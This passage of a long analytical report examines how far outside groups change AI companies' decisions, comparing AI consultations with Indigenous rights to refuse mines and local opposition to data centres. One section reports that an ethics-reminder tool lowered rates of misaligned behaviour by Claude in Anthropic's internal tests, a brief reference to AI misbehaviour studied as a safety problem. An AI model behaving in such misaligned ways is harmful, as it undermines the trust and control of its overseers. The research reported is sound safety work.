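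A written reply from OpenAI to the council in January would show whether the company engaged with the council's reasons. Internal messages might show whether staff or investors cited the council or had objected before it did. Without such documents, the fairest reading is that the council probably contributed to the decision, but that its unanimous opposition was not enough by itself. OpenAI could revive the plan, because the council's role does not include approving launches.

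The case also shows how a company can choose between its own consultations. Many participants in the 2025 survey supported erotica for adults, but the experts opposed it. OpenAI acknowledged that the participants had judged such content without considering children's safety or emotional reliance, so there were good reasons to give the experts more weight. But if OpenAI had launched the product, it could have cited the survey in support. A company that consults several groups with different views can usually find one that agrees with its decision, so a match between the decision and one group's advice is weak evidence that the advice changed anything.

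### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, from 2023, is now mainly of historical interest, but its design made cause and effect much easier to see. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a written set of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's suggestions. Staff merged similar suggestions and turned the result into a public constitution. The public constitution shared about half of its ideas and values with Anthropic's own, and put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility.

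The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The second model showed what the company's own principles would have produced, a baseline that is usually missing. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories, such as race and disability. The two did about equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and people rated them as similarly helpful and harmless. A difference between two models trained in the same way is much better evidence of what the engagement changed than a company's account of what it learned from a meeting, although the staff who edited the public's suggestions also shaped the result.

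Much less reached Anthropic's products. These were research models, and Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. This change is traceable because people outside the company proposed the idea and Anthropic named the project as its source, but it is a small share of what the participants wrote. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains its reasoning, which makes a single borrowed principle harder to trace.

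The participants could change an experimental model a good deal because nothing commercial depended on it. The company alone decided which of their ideas would reach its customers, and the participants had no right to insist on any of them.

### Anthropic's talks with religious and cultural groups

In 2026 Anthropic reported meeting scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It hoped the talks might inform Claude's constitution, which values it trains into the model, and which behaviours it tests. It also wanted to tell participants what it knew about AI and its risks, so the meetings may also have served to persuade them.

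The company traces one experiment to these talks. In a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, discussion kept returning to other people's role in moral development. A mentor can act as an outside conscience when someone is under pressure to act against their own values. Anthropic's staff wondered whether a model could use something similar, and gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude called the tool just before consequential actions, and often noted that it had a conflict of interest. When researchers built the tool into the model's decision-making process, Anthropic found "markedly lower rates of misaligned behavior" on several internal tests.

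This is a more interesting result than a revised sentence in a policy. Staff describe a particular conversation, the idea they took from it and what they built, which makes some influence likely. They would have had little reason to invent the story, since an idea from the company's own researchers would have served just as well. But the announcement gives no figures for the improvement, and Anthropic had not yet worked out how much of it came from the reminder and how much from the pause. A tool that made the model stop without reminding it of anything would help to separate the two. If the pause alone produced most of the improvement, the scholars' idea would still have led to the experiment, but the comparison with a mentor would explain less of the result.

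The other steps are harder. The announcement does not describe what Anthropic planned before the session or list any requests from the guests. Giving Claude the tool was the staff's idea, so the experiment shows that a conversation inspired them, but not that the company gave way to anyone. The announcement also does not state that the tool had reached a product. It names none of the participating groups, so outsiders would find it difficult to ask them whether they wanted something else.

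Participants' public praise does not establish what an engagement changed. The philosopher Meghan Sullivan's improved opinion of Anthropic may well be fair, but it does not show which decisions, if any, the company changed.

Cohen and Suzor have good reason to warn that a company can keep contentious matters out of the discussion. Anthropic began with how to give an AI model a good character. Religious scholars have a great deal to offer on that subject, but the discussion started from the assumption that the company would build the model. Anthropic says many of the conversations will turn only later to AI's effects on work, institutions and the distribution of power. Those conversations will be a better test, because granting a guest's request for a slower release or a limit on the company's own power would cost the company money.

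### When several causes remain

Tracing is good at ruling out influence. If a company had scheduled a change before a meeting, the meeting did not cause it. Tracing can also confirm small effects, such as the sentence on political persuasion or the principle on disability, because few other people were pressing for those exact changes. Expensive decisions, such as abandoning a product, are harder to trace. Lawyers, investors, engineers and critics have usually all had a say by then, and several of them may have had reasons that were each enough to explain the decision. There may then be no single cause to find, even if every document is available.

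An engagement's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the outside group. This is easier to judge when the group has formal powers. If OpenAI's council could have blocked the erotic mode, its unanimous opposition would have stopped the plan in January, whatever investors thought and however well the age check worked. Nobody would have needed to work out the company's reasons. The attorneys general who negotiated over OpenAI's restructuring had this kind of leverage, because the company needed them not to object.

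Without such a power, outsiders depend on records, and the company holds most of them. An independent monitor could read the January correspondence and publish what it showed. Participants with their own funding and the freedom to speak could disclose what they asked for and how the company answered. Outsiders can check for these arrangements before a decision, when there is no outcome to trace and a group is still deciding whether to take part.

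## The right to refuse a mine, and what it changed

OpenAI's well-being council could object to the erotic mode but could not stop it. Some people living near proposed mines have also been able only to object, while others could refuse the mine, sometimes in the same country and facing the same companies. Their experience shows what a right to refuse adds to a right to be heard.

### Two land laws in Australia

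Aboriginal people in Australia's Northern Territory negotiate with mining companies under two federal laws, which makes the Territory a good place to compare a right to refuse with a right to negotiate. The Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act 1976, or Land Rights Act, covers the roughly half of the Territory that Aboriginal trusts own outright. The traditional owners, the groups responsible for a place under Aboriginal law, can refuse a company permission to explore there. Public bodies called land councils organise the owners' meetings and negotiate for them. The Native Title Act 1993 applies across Australia where Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people hold or claim rights under their traditional laws, often on land leased to cattle farmers. For most mines, it gives them only a right to negotiate.

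The difference matters most when talks fail. Under the Land Rights Act, a refusal blocks the application for five years, after which the same company can apply again. The *Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Amendment Act (No. 3) 1987* set out this procedure and let the federal government override a refusal in the national interest. Under the Native Title Act, a company that has negotiated in good faith for six months can ask an arbitrator, usually the National Native Title Tribunal, to approve the project without the holders' agreement.

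The Tribunal rarely refuses a proposal. By June 2024 it had ruled on 200 contested proposals and refused six, according to the Australian Law Reform Commission's report *Fulfilling the Promise of Mabo* (2026). Traditional owners with a right to refuse have refused more often. In 2005–06 the Central Land Council, which covers the southern part of the Northern Territory, consented to 35 exploration applications and refused 15, while companies withdrew another 18. Its *Supplementary Submission to the Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia* (2020) puts refusals at under 15% of the applications that reached the end of the negotiating period in 2019. It says that owners refused only for cultural reasons or when a company had not negotiated in good faith.

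These shares measure slightly different things, because the land council's figures include applications nobody objected to, while the Tribunal hears only disputes the parties could not settle. One would expect a higher share of refusals in such disputes, which makes the Tribunal's 3% more striking.

A refusal can also be temporary. The economist Ian Manning, who reviewed the Land Rights Act's mining rules for a government agency, told Parliament that owners accepted 25% to 30% of second proposals (House of Representatives, *Official Committee Hansard*, 1999). Some had changed their minds after seeing companies keep their promises on neighbouring land.

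### What the owners obtained

Most agreements that Manning saw covered much more than money. They usually protected the environment and sacred sites more strictly than the general law did. Many gave Aboriginal people preference for jobs, and some barred mine workers from keeping guns or vehicles, to stop them hunting in their spare time. The Land Rights Act also requires the federal government to pay an amount equal to the mining royalties from Aboriginal land into an Aboriginal fund, with 30% going to residents of the affected areas.

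Native title holders bargain from a worse position. The Tribunal cannot order a company to share its profits with them, and many people believe it cannot impose financial conditions at all. The ALRC concluded that this puts holders under strong pressure to accept whatever the company offers, because they expect arbitration to leave them worse off. They can seek compensation later, but by March 2026 nobody had won any for such a project through the Act's own 32-year-old scheme. The ALRC's *Review of the Future Acts Regime* (2026) summarises proposals to double the minimum negotiating period to 12 months and let the arbitrator impose financial conditions. These changes would get holders better terms but not a right to refuse.

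The Central Land Council's *Making mining agreements* calls native title rights "much weaker" but says the council has used them to win reasonable payments, jobs and protection for sacred sites. It managed this partly because it negotiates under both laws. Territory officials told Manning that no mining company wanted to fall out with the land councils. A company that treats native title holders badly may later need the same council's help to explore Aboriginal freehold, so some of the leverage from one law probably carries over to the other. If so, comparing the two laws within the Territory understates the difference that a right to refuse makes.

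The same councils have less success when a government only consults them. The Northern and Central Land Councils complain in their comments on a government proposal, *Draft Northern Territory Minerals Industry Plan* (2024), that the Territory adopted none of their substantive recommendations on mining law reform. They had sent 53 recommendations in one 65-page submission, and had 19 days to comment on a bill to change royalties. This is one side's account, but the councils have lawyers, mining specialists and decades of experience, so their poor results are hard to blame on weak advocacy.

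### Did the right to refuse drive companies away?

The federal industry department, ISR, argued that the Land Rights Act's mining rules impeded exploration and so hurt the Territory's economy, including Aboriginal people. Early figures give it some support. The Northern Territory Parliament's *Question 110 Answered* gives the number of exploration licences granted, and the Northern Territory Parliament's *Question 121 Answered* gives the refusals:

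| Four years from 1987–88 to 1990–91 | Licences granted | Applications refused |
|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal land | 25 | 75 |
| Pastoral leases | 1,088 | 292 |

The answers leave out who refused each application, and the refusals on pastoral leases show that the government itself turned down many. Negotiations also took two years or more, so many applications were still pending. But the gap is so wide that these explanations are unlikely to account for all of it.

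Later evidence is better for the owners. In a paper attached to the Central and Northern Land Councils' *Submission to the Inquiry into Resources Exploration Impediments* (2002), Manning found that the Territory's share of Australian spending on mineral exploration rose from 6% in 1982–88 to nearly 10% in 1989–96, when the right to refuse was fully in force. He attributed most of the variation to mineral prices, especially for uranium and gold. The land councils had paid for this paper, but he had reached similar conclusions for the government agency three years earlier. By the Central Land Council's count, 63% of the holes companies had drilled in its region since 2004 were on Aboriginal land, which makes up about half the region.

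For decades, companies waited an average of about two and a half years for an answer from the Central Land Council, though the average fell to 1.3 years by 2018–19. Companies cause some of the delay themselves. The council says 60% of the applications that reached the deadline in 2019 came from firms that were holding land they could not afford to explore and hoping a larger company would buy them out.

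### Jabiluka and consent that owners give only once

Traditional owners lose most of their power once they agree to exploration. EDO, a legal charity, explains that they then have no legal right to refuse a mine. Companies reasonably argue that without this rule, they could spend millions finding a deposit, and owners could then demand much more money because the companies had already spent so much. But the rule makes owners decide when they know least. Manning told the House of Representatives committee that nobody could easily foresee what kind of mine might follow, so agreements described the mine only in general terms.

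Jabiluka, a uranium deposit on the land of the Mirarr people and surrounded by Kakadu National Park, shows what can go wrong when people cannot withdraw consent. The Northern Land Council agreed to a mine there in 1982, and the Mirarr have long said that their elders gave in under pressure. Energy Resources of Australia (ERA) bought the project in 1991 and started a tunnel in 1998 over the objections of the senior traditional owner, Yvonne Margarula. The Mirarr had no veto because the 1982 agreement still stood, so they campaigned against the mine. Thousands of people joined a blockade, police made more than 500 arrests, and the Mirarr took their case to UNESCO's World Heritage Committee. ERA stopped work, later refilled the tunnel, and in 2005 signed an agreement not to mine without the Mirarr's consent.

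The low price of uranium, which Manning put at $7 to $9 a pound in 2002, gave ERA another reason to stop. But ERA still did not mine when the price passed $130 a pound in 2007. The new contract most likely explains why, although ERA's parent company, Rio Tinto, also had a reputation to protect. In 2024 the Territory government refused to renew the lease.

### How an unused right can raise the price

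An invented example shows how a right to refuse can help people who never use it. Suppose a mine is worth 100 to a company and would do 40 worth of harm to a community. The community has a right to be heard but not to refuse the mine. It can protest, which would delay the mine and cost the company 10, so the company will pay at most 10 to avoid a protest. Even with that payment, the community ends up 30 worse off.

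If the community has a right to refuse, it will not accept less than 40, which would only cover the harm, and the company will not pay more than 100. That leaves a gain of 60 to share. If they split it evenly, the company pays 70, which is 40 for the harm plus 30 for half the gain. The mine goes ahead with or without the right to refuse, but the community gets at least seven times as much with it.

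If the harm is 120 instead, the company cannot afford to make up for it. Only the right to refuse stops the mine.

| | Harm of 40 | Harm of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Right to be heard, and protest that costs the company 10 | Mine goes ahead; company pays at most 10; community loses at least 30 overall | Mine goes ahead; company pays at most 10; community loses at least 110 overall |
| Right to refuse, with an even split of any gain | Mine goes ahead; company pays 70; each side gains 30 | No mine |

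More generally, if the mine is worth V and the harm is H, an even split gives a payment of (V + H)/2 when V is larger than H. A community that can only protest gets no more than the protest would cost the company, no matter how great the harm is.

Arbitration like Australia's is much closer to a right to be heard than to a right to refuse. Suppose a mine would gain the company 100 and lose the community 40, and both sides expect an arbitrator to approve it 97 times in 100, as the Tribunal has, and to award the community nothing. Without a deal, the company can expect to gain 97 on average and the community to lose 38.8, for a combined gain of 58.2. A deal would bring the combined gain to 60, leaving only 1.8 to share. Splitting that evenly means the company pays the community about 2. Real companies pay more, because arbitration takes time and money and they want good relations with the neighbours.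 But the calculation shows why people with a formal role in negotiations may still have to accept a poor offer.

An even split is an assumption. A poor community that needs money soon may settle for little more than 40, and a company with other deposits to develop can threaten to leave. The owners of a sacred site may also refuse any sum if a mine would destroy it, which is one reason refusals in the Northern Territory have never disappeared.

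The example also leaves out the mine's benefit to the rest of the country. Suppose the mine that does 120 worth of harm would bring in another 50 in taxes. It would then be worth 150 in total, more than the harm it does, but the company still could not afford to win consent. Governments make this argument when they want the power to override refusals, and it is a fair one. But a government could add some of the expected taxes to the company's offer and leave the decision to the community.

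### What a week's delay costs

Protest was worth only 10 in the example, but it can be worth far more. In *Conflict Translates Environmental and Social Risk into Business Costs* (2014), Daniel Franks and colleagues estimated that a mining project with capital costs of $3 billion to $5 billion loses roughly $20 million in net present value for each week of delayed production. Net present value counts money earned later as worth less than money earned now. Most of the loss comes from lost or postponed sales. At that rate, a six-month stoppage would cost about $520 million, or between 10% and 17% of the cost of building the mine.

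Franks and colleagues interviewed 45 people, mostly finance, legal and community relations staff in the industry, and examined 50 conflicts between companies and communities. The weekly figure comes from companies' own accounts rather than audited records. It applies to very large mines, and a small firm still looking for minerals has little production to delay. The study cannot show what delay costs on average, because the researchers chose conflicts that were already serious.

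Protest can substitute for a right to refuse, but it is dangerous and less reliable. Half of the 50 conflicts involved a blockade, and about two in five involved a death. A company may also respond to protest by paying for extra security instead of offering better terms. A group can organise only a limited number of blockades, but it can use a legal right every time a company applies.

### Consultation without refusal in Peru and Bolivia

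Peru passed its Prior Consultation Law in 2011, two years after 33 people died at Bagua in a clash over opening the Amazon to investment. The law requires the state to consult Indigenous peoples before approving projects that affect them. An agreement binds both sides, but if they cannot agree, the state decides.

The energy and mines ministry completed no mining consultations until 2015. It also scheduled them late, just before a company received final permission to start work. By then the company usually had its concession and an approved environmental study, so the main decisions had already been made without the people the ministry was consulting. Some of the first consultations ended at preparatory meetings, before the dialogue stage.

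Oil consultations went further but had the same limit. In 2015 the government held talks about Lot 192, an oil field in the northern Amazon where decades of spills had polluted the land and rivers. It reached agreement with some Indigenous federations, but others wanted firmer commitments on compensation and a share of the income. The government closed the talks and awarded a new contract anyway.

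Bolivia has consulted Indigenous communities about gas projects since 2007, under a left-wing government that had championed their rights but needed gas revenue to pay for social programmes. In 2015 it limited the process to 45 days. Marcela Torres Wong, a political scientist who compared consultations in Bolivia, Peru and Mexico, found that they overwhelmingly ended with approval of the project. People may approve because they have won good terms. But where the state can go ahead anyway, they may approve because refusing would only lose them the compensation.

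Consultation still helped some communities. *New mechanisms of participation in extractive governance* (2017), the introduction to a collection of case studies, describes how Bolivia's Guaraní people used it to challenge the companies' information, seek changes to gas projects, negotiate compensation and set up their own environmental monitoring. In the northern Peruvian Amazon, communities documented oil pollution and influenced the approval of environmental standards. None of these gains required a veto. They affected how companies extracted oil and gas, but the communities did not get to decide whether extraction should happen.

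### Towns that held their own votes

Some communities without a right to refuse organised votes of their own. Three became well known:

| Town and date | Turnout | Voted against | What happened to the mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tambogrande, Peru, June 2002 | About 73% | About 94% | Manhattan Minerals lost its option on the deposit in 2003; nobody has built the mine |
| Esquel, Argentina, March 2003 | About 75% | 81% | Meridian Gold suspended the project; nobody has built the mine |
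| Cajamarca, Colombia, March 2017 | About 39% | 98% | AngloGold Ashanti stopped exploration at La Colosa but kept its mining rights |

Tambogrande's gold lay partly under the town, in a valley that grows limes and mangoes, and Manhattan planned to move thousands of people. Peru's government said the vote had no legal force. Officially, the project ended in December 2003 because Manhattan had not met the state's financial conditions. The vote may have contributed to that failure, since few investors want to finance a mine that nearly the whole town opposes. But Manhattan was a small company and might have struggled to raise the money anyway.

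The link in Esquel is clearer. The vote was not binding there either, but within weeks the province of Chubut banned open-pit metal mining and the use of cyanide in mineral processing. In December 2021 the provincial legislature voted to allow mining on the central plateau, well away from Esquel. After large protests, it repealed the law within days. The ban has therefore lasted both because it was law and because people were ready to defend it.

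Colombian law gave Cajamarca's vote more weight, since local votes were binding if at least a third of registered voters took part. Farmers and other residents who could not claim Indigenous peoples' right to consultation could also vote. Turnout passed the threshold, but most registered voters did not take part, which left their views open to dispute. Supporters of the mine had mostly stayed at home, so the 98% vote against it does not mean that 98% of the town opposed it. AngloGold Ashanti cited the vote when it stopped work a month later.

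The national government insisted that a town could not cancel existing mining rights, and other towns planned votes of their own. In October 2018 Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled that such votes could not ban mining or oil extraction, because minerals underground belong to the state. It told Congress to create another way for local people to take part in these decisions. The ruling came from a dispute over an oil project in a different town, but it removed the legal basis for future votes like Cajamarca's, which had depended on a different reading of the law.

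### An agreement made before the decision

British Columbia has tried to write consent into its own approval process. In 2019 the Canadian province passed a law to bring its rules into line with the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Under Section 7, the province and an Indigenous government can sign an agreement that makes certain provincial decisions require the Indigenous government's consent. The Tahltan Central Government signed the first such agreement in June 2022. It covers the environmental assessment of Skeena Resources' plan to reopen Eskay Creek, a former gold and silver mine on Tahltan land.

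This design avoids some of the problems found elsewhere. The Tahltan knew before the assessment began that the province would need their consent, and they could judge a detailed plan for a particular mine, whereas traditional owners in the Northern Territory have to decide before anyone knows whether there will be a mine.

Eskay Creek was a relatively easy place to start, though. An earlier mine had operated there until 2008 and employed Tahltan people, and the Tahltan government had invested C$5 million in Skeena in 2021. The investment gave the Tahltan a share in any success, and so a financial reason to consent. The province chose to sign the agreement, and no general rule obliges it to offer the same terms for every mine. A refusal of a project the province badly wanted would be a much harder test.

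### How a right to refuse fails

A company or government may be able to choose who gives consent. The Philippines has one of the world's strongest consent laws, the Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act of 1997, under which a national commission certifies that a community has agreed. At Mount Canatuan on the island of Mindanao, the Canadian company TVI wanted to mine gold on land the Subanon people regard as sacred. In 2002 the commission recognised a new council of elders, which supported the mine. Traditional leaders said the council did not represent them and that many of its members came from elsewhere, but its consent allowed the mine to go ahead. A Subanon customary court rejected the council's authority in 2007, and TVI did not take part in a ritual to make amends for its conduct until 2011.

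Disagreement within a community causes trouble even when nobody manufactures consent. Manning found that it was a major cause of delay in the Northern Territory. Land councils sometimes dealt with it by dividing an application, so that exploration went ahead only on the land of people who wanted it. That works when different families are responsible for different places, but not when one mine would pollute a river that everybody uses. The community then needs a rule for deciding whose refusal counts. Requiring unanimity lets one person block a project that the others want, but if a bare majority can consent, a company needs to win over only slightly more than half of the people.

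Governments can also take the right away for the mines they most want. The Land Rights Act exempted the Ranger uranium mine, near Jabiluka, from the start, and Ranger produced uranium on Mirarr land for about 40 years despite the owners' opposition. The Act also lets the government override any other refusal in the national interest. No government had used this power by 2002, but it may still have influenced negotiations, because owners who think a government might override their refusal have a reason to accept a lower offer.

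An agreement with good terms can still leave a community with less power than before if people sign away the right to object, as later became clear at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia.

### Has the industry captured the consent rules?

Some political economists argue that mining companies have responded to the idea of consent by adopting the word and weakening what it requires. On this view, the turning point was the World Bank's 2004 formula of consultation leading to "broad community support", which let a company show that it had support without giving communities a way to refuse. The loose idea of a social licence also helped companies weaken consent, and private agreements with chosen local groups rewarded supporters and made opposition harder. Companies could do this without bribery, by helping to write the standards and accepting the principle of listening. People who still objected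 had to protest, often at great risk.

This argument explains the timing of consultations in Peru quite well, and it fits the Philippine case. It is less good at explaining why the IFC began requiring consent in 2012, after years in which the weaker formula had suited its clients. Salcito found hardly any IFC projects with a documented consent process that communities had accepted, so defenders of the argument can argue that the new rule changed little in practice. But companies ignoring a rule is a different problem from companies having written it, and better monitoring might stop them from ignoring it.

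*New mechanisms of participation in extractive governance* partly answers the critics. It shares much of their suspicion, and its introduction accepts that official consultations are often empty procedures, but it objects to treating communities as passive. The Guaraní used consultation as one part of a longer struggle for land and self-government. A study of a dam in Colombia's Northern Cauca region found that the process depended on how well the affected communities had organised, and that taking part helped them organise better. Ciaran O'Faircheallaigh, writing about communities that assess projects for themselves, likewise argues that agreements work best alongside alliances, protests and court cases.

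These studies cover particular places and don't measure how often such efforts succeed. They also don't answer the critics' main complaint, because a well-organised community may still have no legal way to stop a mine. Tambogrande and Esquel did stop theirs, but they had to organise their own votes.

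## Who can refuse an AI developer

Nobody outside an AI company gets a vote on whether it trains or releases a model, as people in Esquel did on their mine. But some bodies can stop other decisions that developers make:

| Who holds the power | What they can stop | What outside groups can do |
|---|---|---|
| Local councils and voters | A data centre on a particular site | Speak at hearings, campaign, put a ban on the ballot |
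| State governors and legislatures | Large data centres anywhere in the state | Lobby for a temporary or permanent ban |
| State attorneys general | Changes to a charity that controls a developer | Send petitions and legal arguments |
| The OpenAI Foundation's board | The release of an OpenAI model | Try to persuade the directors |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nothing directly, but it elects most of the directors | Try to persuade the trustees |
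| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta's decision to remove or keep a particular post | Appeal as users, or send comments on a case |

Apart from voters, none of these is a civil society group. A charity or residents' association cannot refuse a developer itself, so it has to persuade someone who can.

### Data centres and their neighbours

Of everything an AI company needs, a data centre is most like a mine. It takes up land, uses a great deal of electricity and often water, and needs permits. Its neighbours put up with the noise and may have to help pay for new power lines.

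Local opposition now blocks or delays many of these projects in the United States. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts 75 such projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the second-quarter count was 45 projects worth $68 billion, more than half of the large developments Data Center Watch began tracking in that period.

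"Blocked or delayed" covers both canceled projects and ones waiting for a hearing. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports a narrower count by the climate company Relae, which includes only projects that opposition stopped. Relae found 16 in the third quarter, worth $64 billion, up from seven a year earlier. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts cancellations in the same quarter at about $130 billion, twice Relae's figure. The dollar amounts are rough, partly because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. But Heatmap News also found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled, which is a high rate by the standards of mining.

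Local governments stopped 11 of Relae's 16 projects, seven by formally denying them and four through zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five. A developer may withdraw because it expects a refusal from someone more powerful than the neighbours. *Texas data center project pulled after facing community backlash* (Huff, 2026) reports that Diode Ventures cancelled a project in rural Texas, citing the governor's tougher stance. *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Amazon dropped four planned data centres in Northern Virginia after local opposition and that the land will go to housing and other uses.

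Some residents have used the ballot instead. In June 2026, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres. In November, 41 local measures about data centres were on ballots in ten states, and voters chose restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures, and several towns there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting these projects for years before the issue became popular.

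Courts can take away a community's power to refuse a project, as Colombia's did with towns opposed to mining. In Frederick County, Maryland, the county council approved a 2,614-acre zone for data centres, and residents planned a referendum to undo it. The state's Supreme Court blocked the referendum because zoning decisions there are not subject to referendums.

States have begun to act too. In July 2026 New York's governor imposed the country's first statewide moratorium, or temporary ban, on large new data centres. It can last up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). It covers projects that need more than 50 megawatts, while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Maine's legislature approved a moratorium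 earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

### Saline Township's refusal

A community can refuse a data centre and still get one. Saline Township in Michigan has 2,277 residents and a lot of farmland. Related Digital, a property developer, wanted to build a data centre there on 250 acres of a 575-acre site. Pitcock (2025), of Oracle, confirms in *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan* that Oracle would run it for OpenAI.

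On September 10, 2025, the township board voted 4–1 against rezoning the land. The treasurer said the project conflicted with the township's master plan and emergency services were not ready for it. Two days later, Related Digital and the landowners sued. They accused the township of exclusionary zoning, which Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court* describes as unfairly limiting what owners can build on their land. The township was vulnerable because it had no industrial areas. Its lawyers warned that it might have to pay damages, and residents had heard about a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community in a zoning dispute. The board settled within weeks.

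According to Planet Detroit (2025), Related Digital's settlement with the township committed it to pay $8 million for local fire services, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for community projects. It also agreed not to expand the site or use water for cooling, and to keep noise below 55 decibels. The payments total 0.2% of the project's reported cost of $7 billion. Tim Bruneau, a resident, thought the township should have asked for much more or refused to settle. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, called the deal "the lesser of two evils" and argued that the township would have got none of these protections if it had lost in court.

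They may both be right. The township had a formal right to refuse, but it expected a court to overrule a refusal. That left it in much the same position as Australia's native title holders, who negotiate knowing that an arbitrator will probably approve the mine, and it got a similarly modest offer.

Residents tried and failed to reopen the matter. In January 2026 the board rezoned the land, then reversed the vote, which left residents with no rezoning to challenge in a referendum. ClickOnDetroit (2026) reports that the project went ahead anyway under the court settlement. According to Planet Detroit, a judge also refused to let a neighbour, Kathryn Haushalter, intervene in the case. She had alleged that the township never voted in public to settle.

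### Lancaster's benefit agreement

The city of Lancaster, Pennsylvania, negotiated before there was a lawsuit. In late 2025 it signed a 20-year community benefits agreement with Chirisa Technology Parks, which is developing AI data centres on two sites in the city. World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* notes that mining companies have long used such contracts, but this was one of the first for a data centre.

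Some of the terms are strict. City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement* says that each site may use at most 20,000 gallons of city water a day, whereas the previous user averaged at least 100,000. The owners must pay $10 million into an economic development fund and another $10 million into a clean energy fund. Anyone who buys the property takes on the same obligations. If the owners do not fix a breach within 30 to 60 days of a warning, the city can go to court and, in the most serious cases, seek to have the data centre shut down.

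Other terms are weaker than they look. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* notes that the owners can meet the promise of 100% clean energy by buying credits, and that if they break it, they only have to make payments from a $10 million reserve. The noise limit appears to apply to each site separately, so the two sites' combined noise could exceed it. The owners must make "good faith efforts" to hire locally but don't have to hire a set number of people. A community group said it saw a version of the text only two days before the council voted, so residents had little chance to improve it.

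Lancaster still did better than many places, and it gave no city tax breaks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* compares ten agreements, most of which the Federation had to obtain through public records requests. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, the developer will pay $18 million into a community fund, while the city gives back an estimated $529 million in property tax over 20 years. The city also expects to keep a large amount of tax, so the deal isn't necessarily bad, but the fund looks much less generous next to the rebate.

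An agreement can also limit what a community may do later. In DeKalb, Illinois, new local rules do not apply to the project unless the developer chooses to accept them. Frederick County agreed to freeze its zoning laws during construction in exchange for more than $110 million. The county gave up a power it may want if the data centre turns out worse than expected.

### Building first in Memphis

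The other way to avoid a refusal is to build before anyone can refuse. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre in about four months. It stands near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had a good deal of industrial pollution. Several city councillors learned of the project only when xAI and local business leaders announced it. *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, an opinion piece in Basis Point Insight, accuses xAI of building the data centre "furtively".

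The grid could not yet supply enough electricity, so xAI brought in gas turbines and ran them without air permits, arguing that temporary equipment did not need permits. Campaigners' aerial photographs showed up to 35 turbines in 2025. That July the county health department granted a permit for 15 of them. Residents spoke at public hearings, but by then the data centre was running and they were already breathing the exhaust. A refusal would have meant shutting down a working plant, which is much harder for a county official to order than delaying one that has not been built.

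A company racing its competitors has good reason to start early and apply for its permits later, unless it is likely to face fines or a shutdown order that would make this expensive. xAI did something similar for its next data centre, placing turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

### The promises on electricity bills

Far more people pay electricity bills than live beside a data centre, so rising bills gave the opposition a much wider audience. Developers responded in 2026. In January Microsoft and OpenAI promised to pay their own way on energy so that their data centres would not push up other people's bills. In February Anthropic promised to cover the full cost of the grid upgrades its data centres need. In March seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a White House pledge to provide or pay for the power their data centres use.

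The timing suggests that public anger was a major cause, though the White House also wanted lower bills before the midterm elections. The pledges are voluntary, and households can't check them because a bill doesn't show how much of an increase came from a data centre. State regulators can make such a pledge binding by charging data centres a separate rate. Most of the 12 state measures that the Federation of American Scientists reviewed concern who pays for power, water and the grid.

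### What the opposition won

Opponents have stopped data centres at particular sites, and elsewhere they have won money, limits on water use and noise, and promises about bills. They have not shown that they reduced the total computing power developers obtain. A developer that one town refuses can often try another, and Heatmap News estimates that the largest technology companies will spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026.

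An important difference from mining is that a company can build a data centre elsewhere, whereas gold has to be dug up where it is. In the earlier invented example, a mine was worth 100 to a company and did 40 worth of harm to its neighbours. Suppose a data centre has the same figures, but the company could build one in a second town that would be worth 90. It will pay the first town at most 10, the difference between the two sites. The first town needs at least 40 to make up for the harm, so it refuses, and the data centre goes to the second town.

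Suppose that the second town can also refuse and also needs 40. The second site is then worth only 50 to the company, so the company will pay the first town up to 50 rather than move. Both sides can gain from a payment between 40 and 50. A town's right to refuse is therefore worth more when other towns have one too, and a statewide ban or many local ballot measures can help communities that never refuse anything. The Federation of American Scientists found that local officials had few organised ways to learn from each other's negotiations, which mostly helps developers.

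### OpenAI's restructuring

The biggest decision by a frontier developer that outsiders have helped to change was about who controls OpenAI. OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and later set up a business that the charity controlled and that limited investors' profits. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The new corporation would run OpenAI, and the charity would lose control. The charity would own shares in the corporation and spend the proceeds on charitable work in areas such as health and education.

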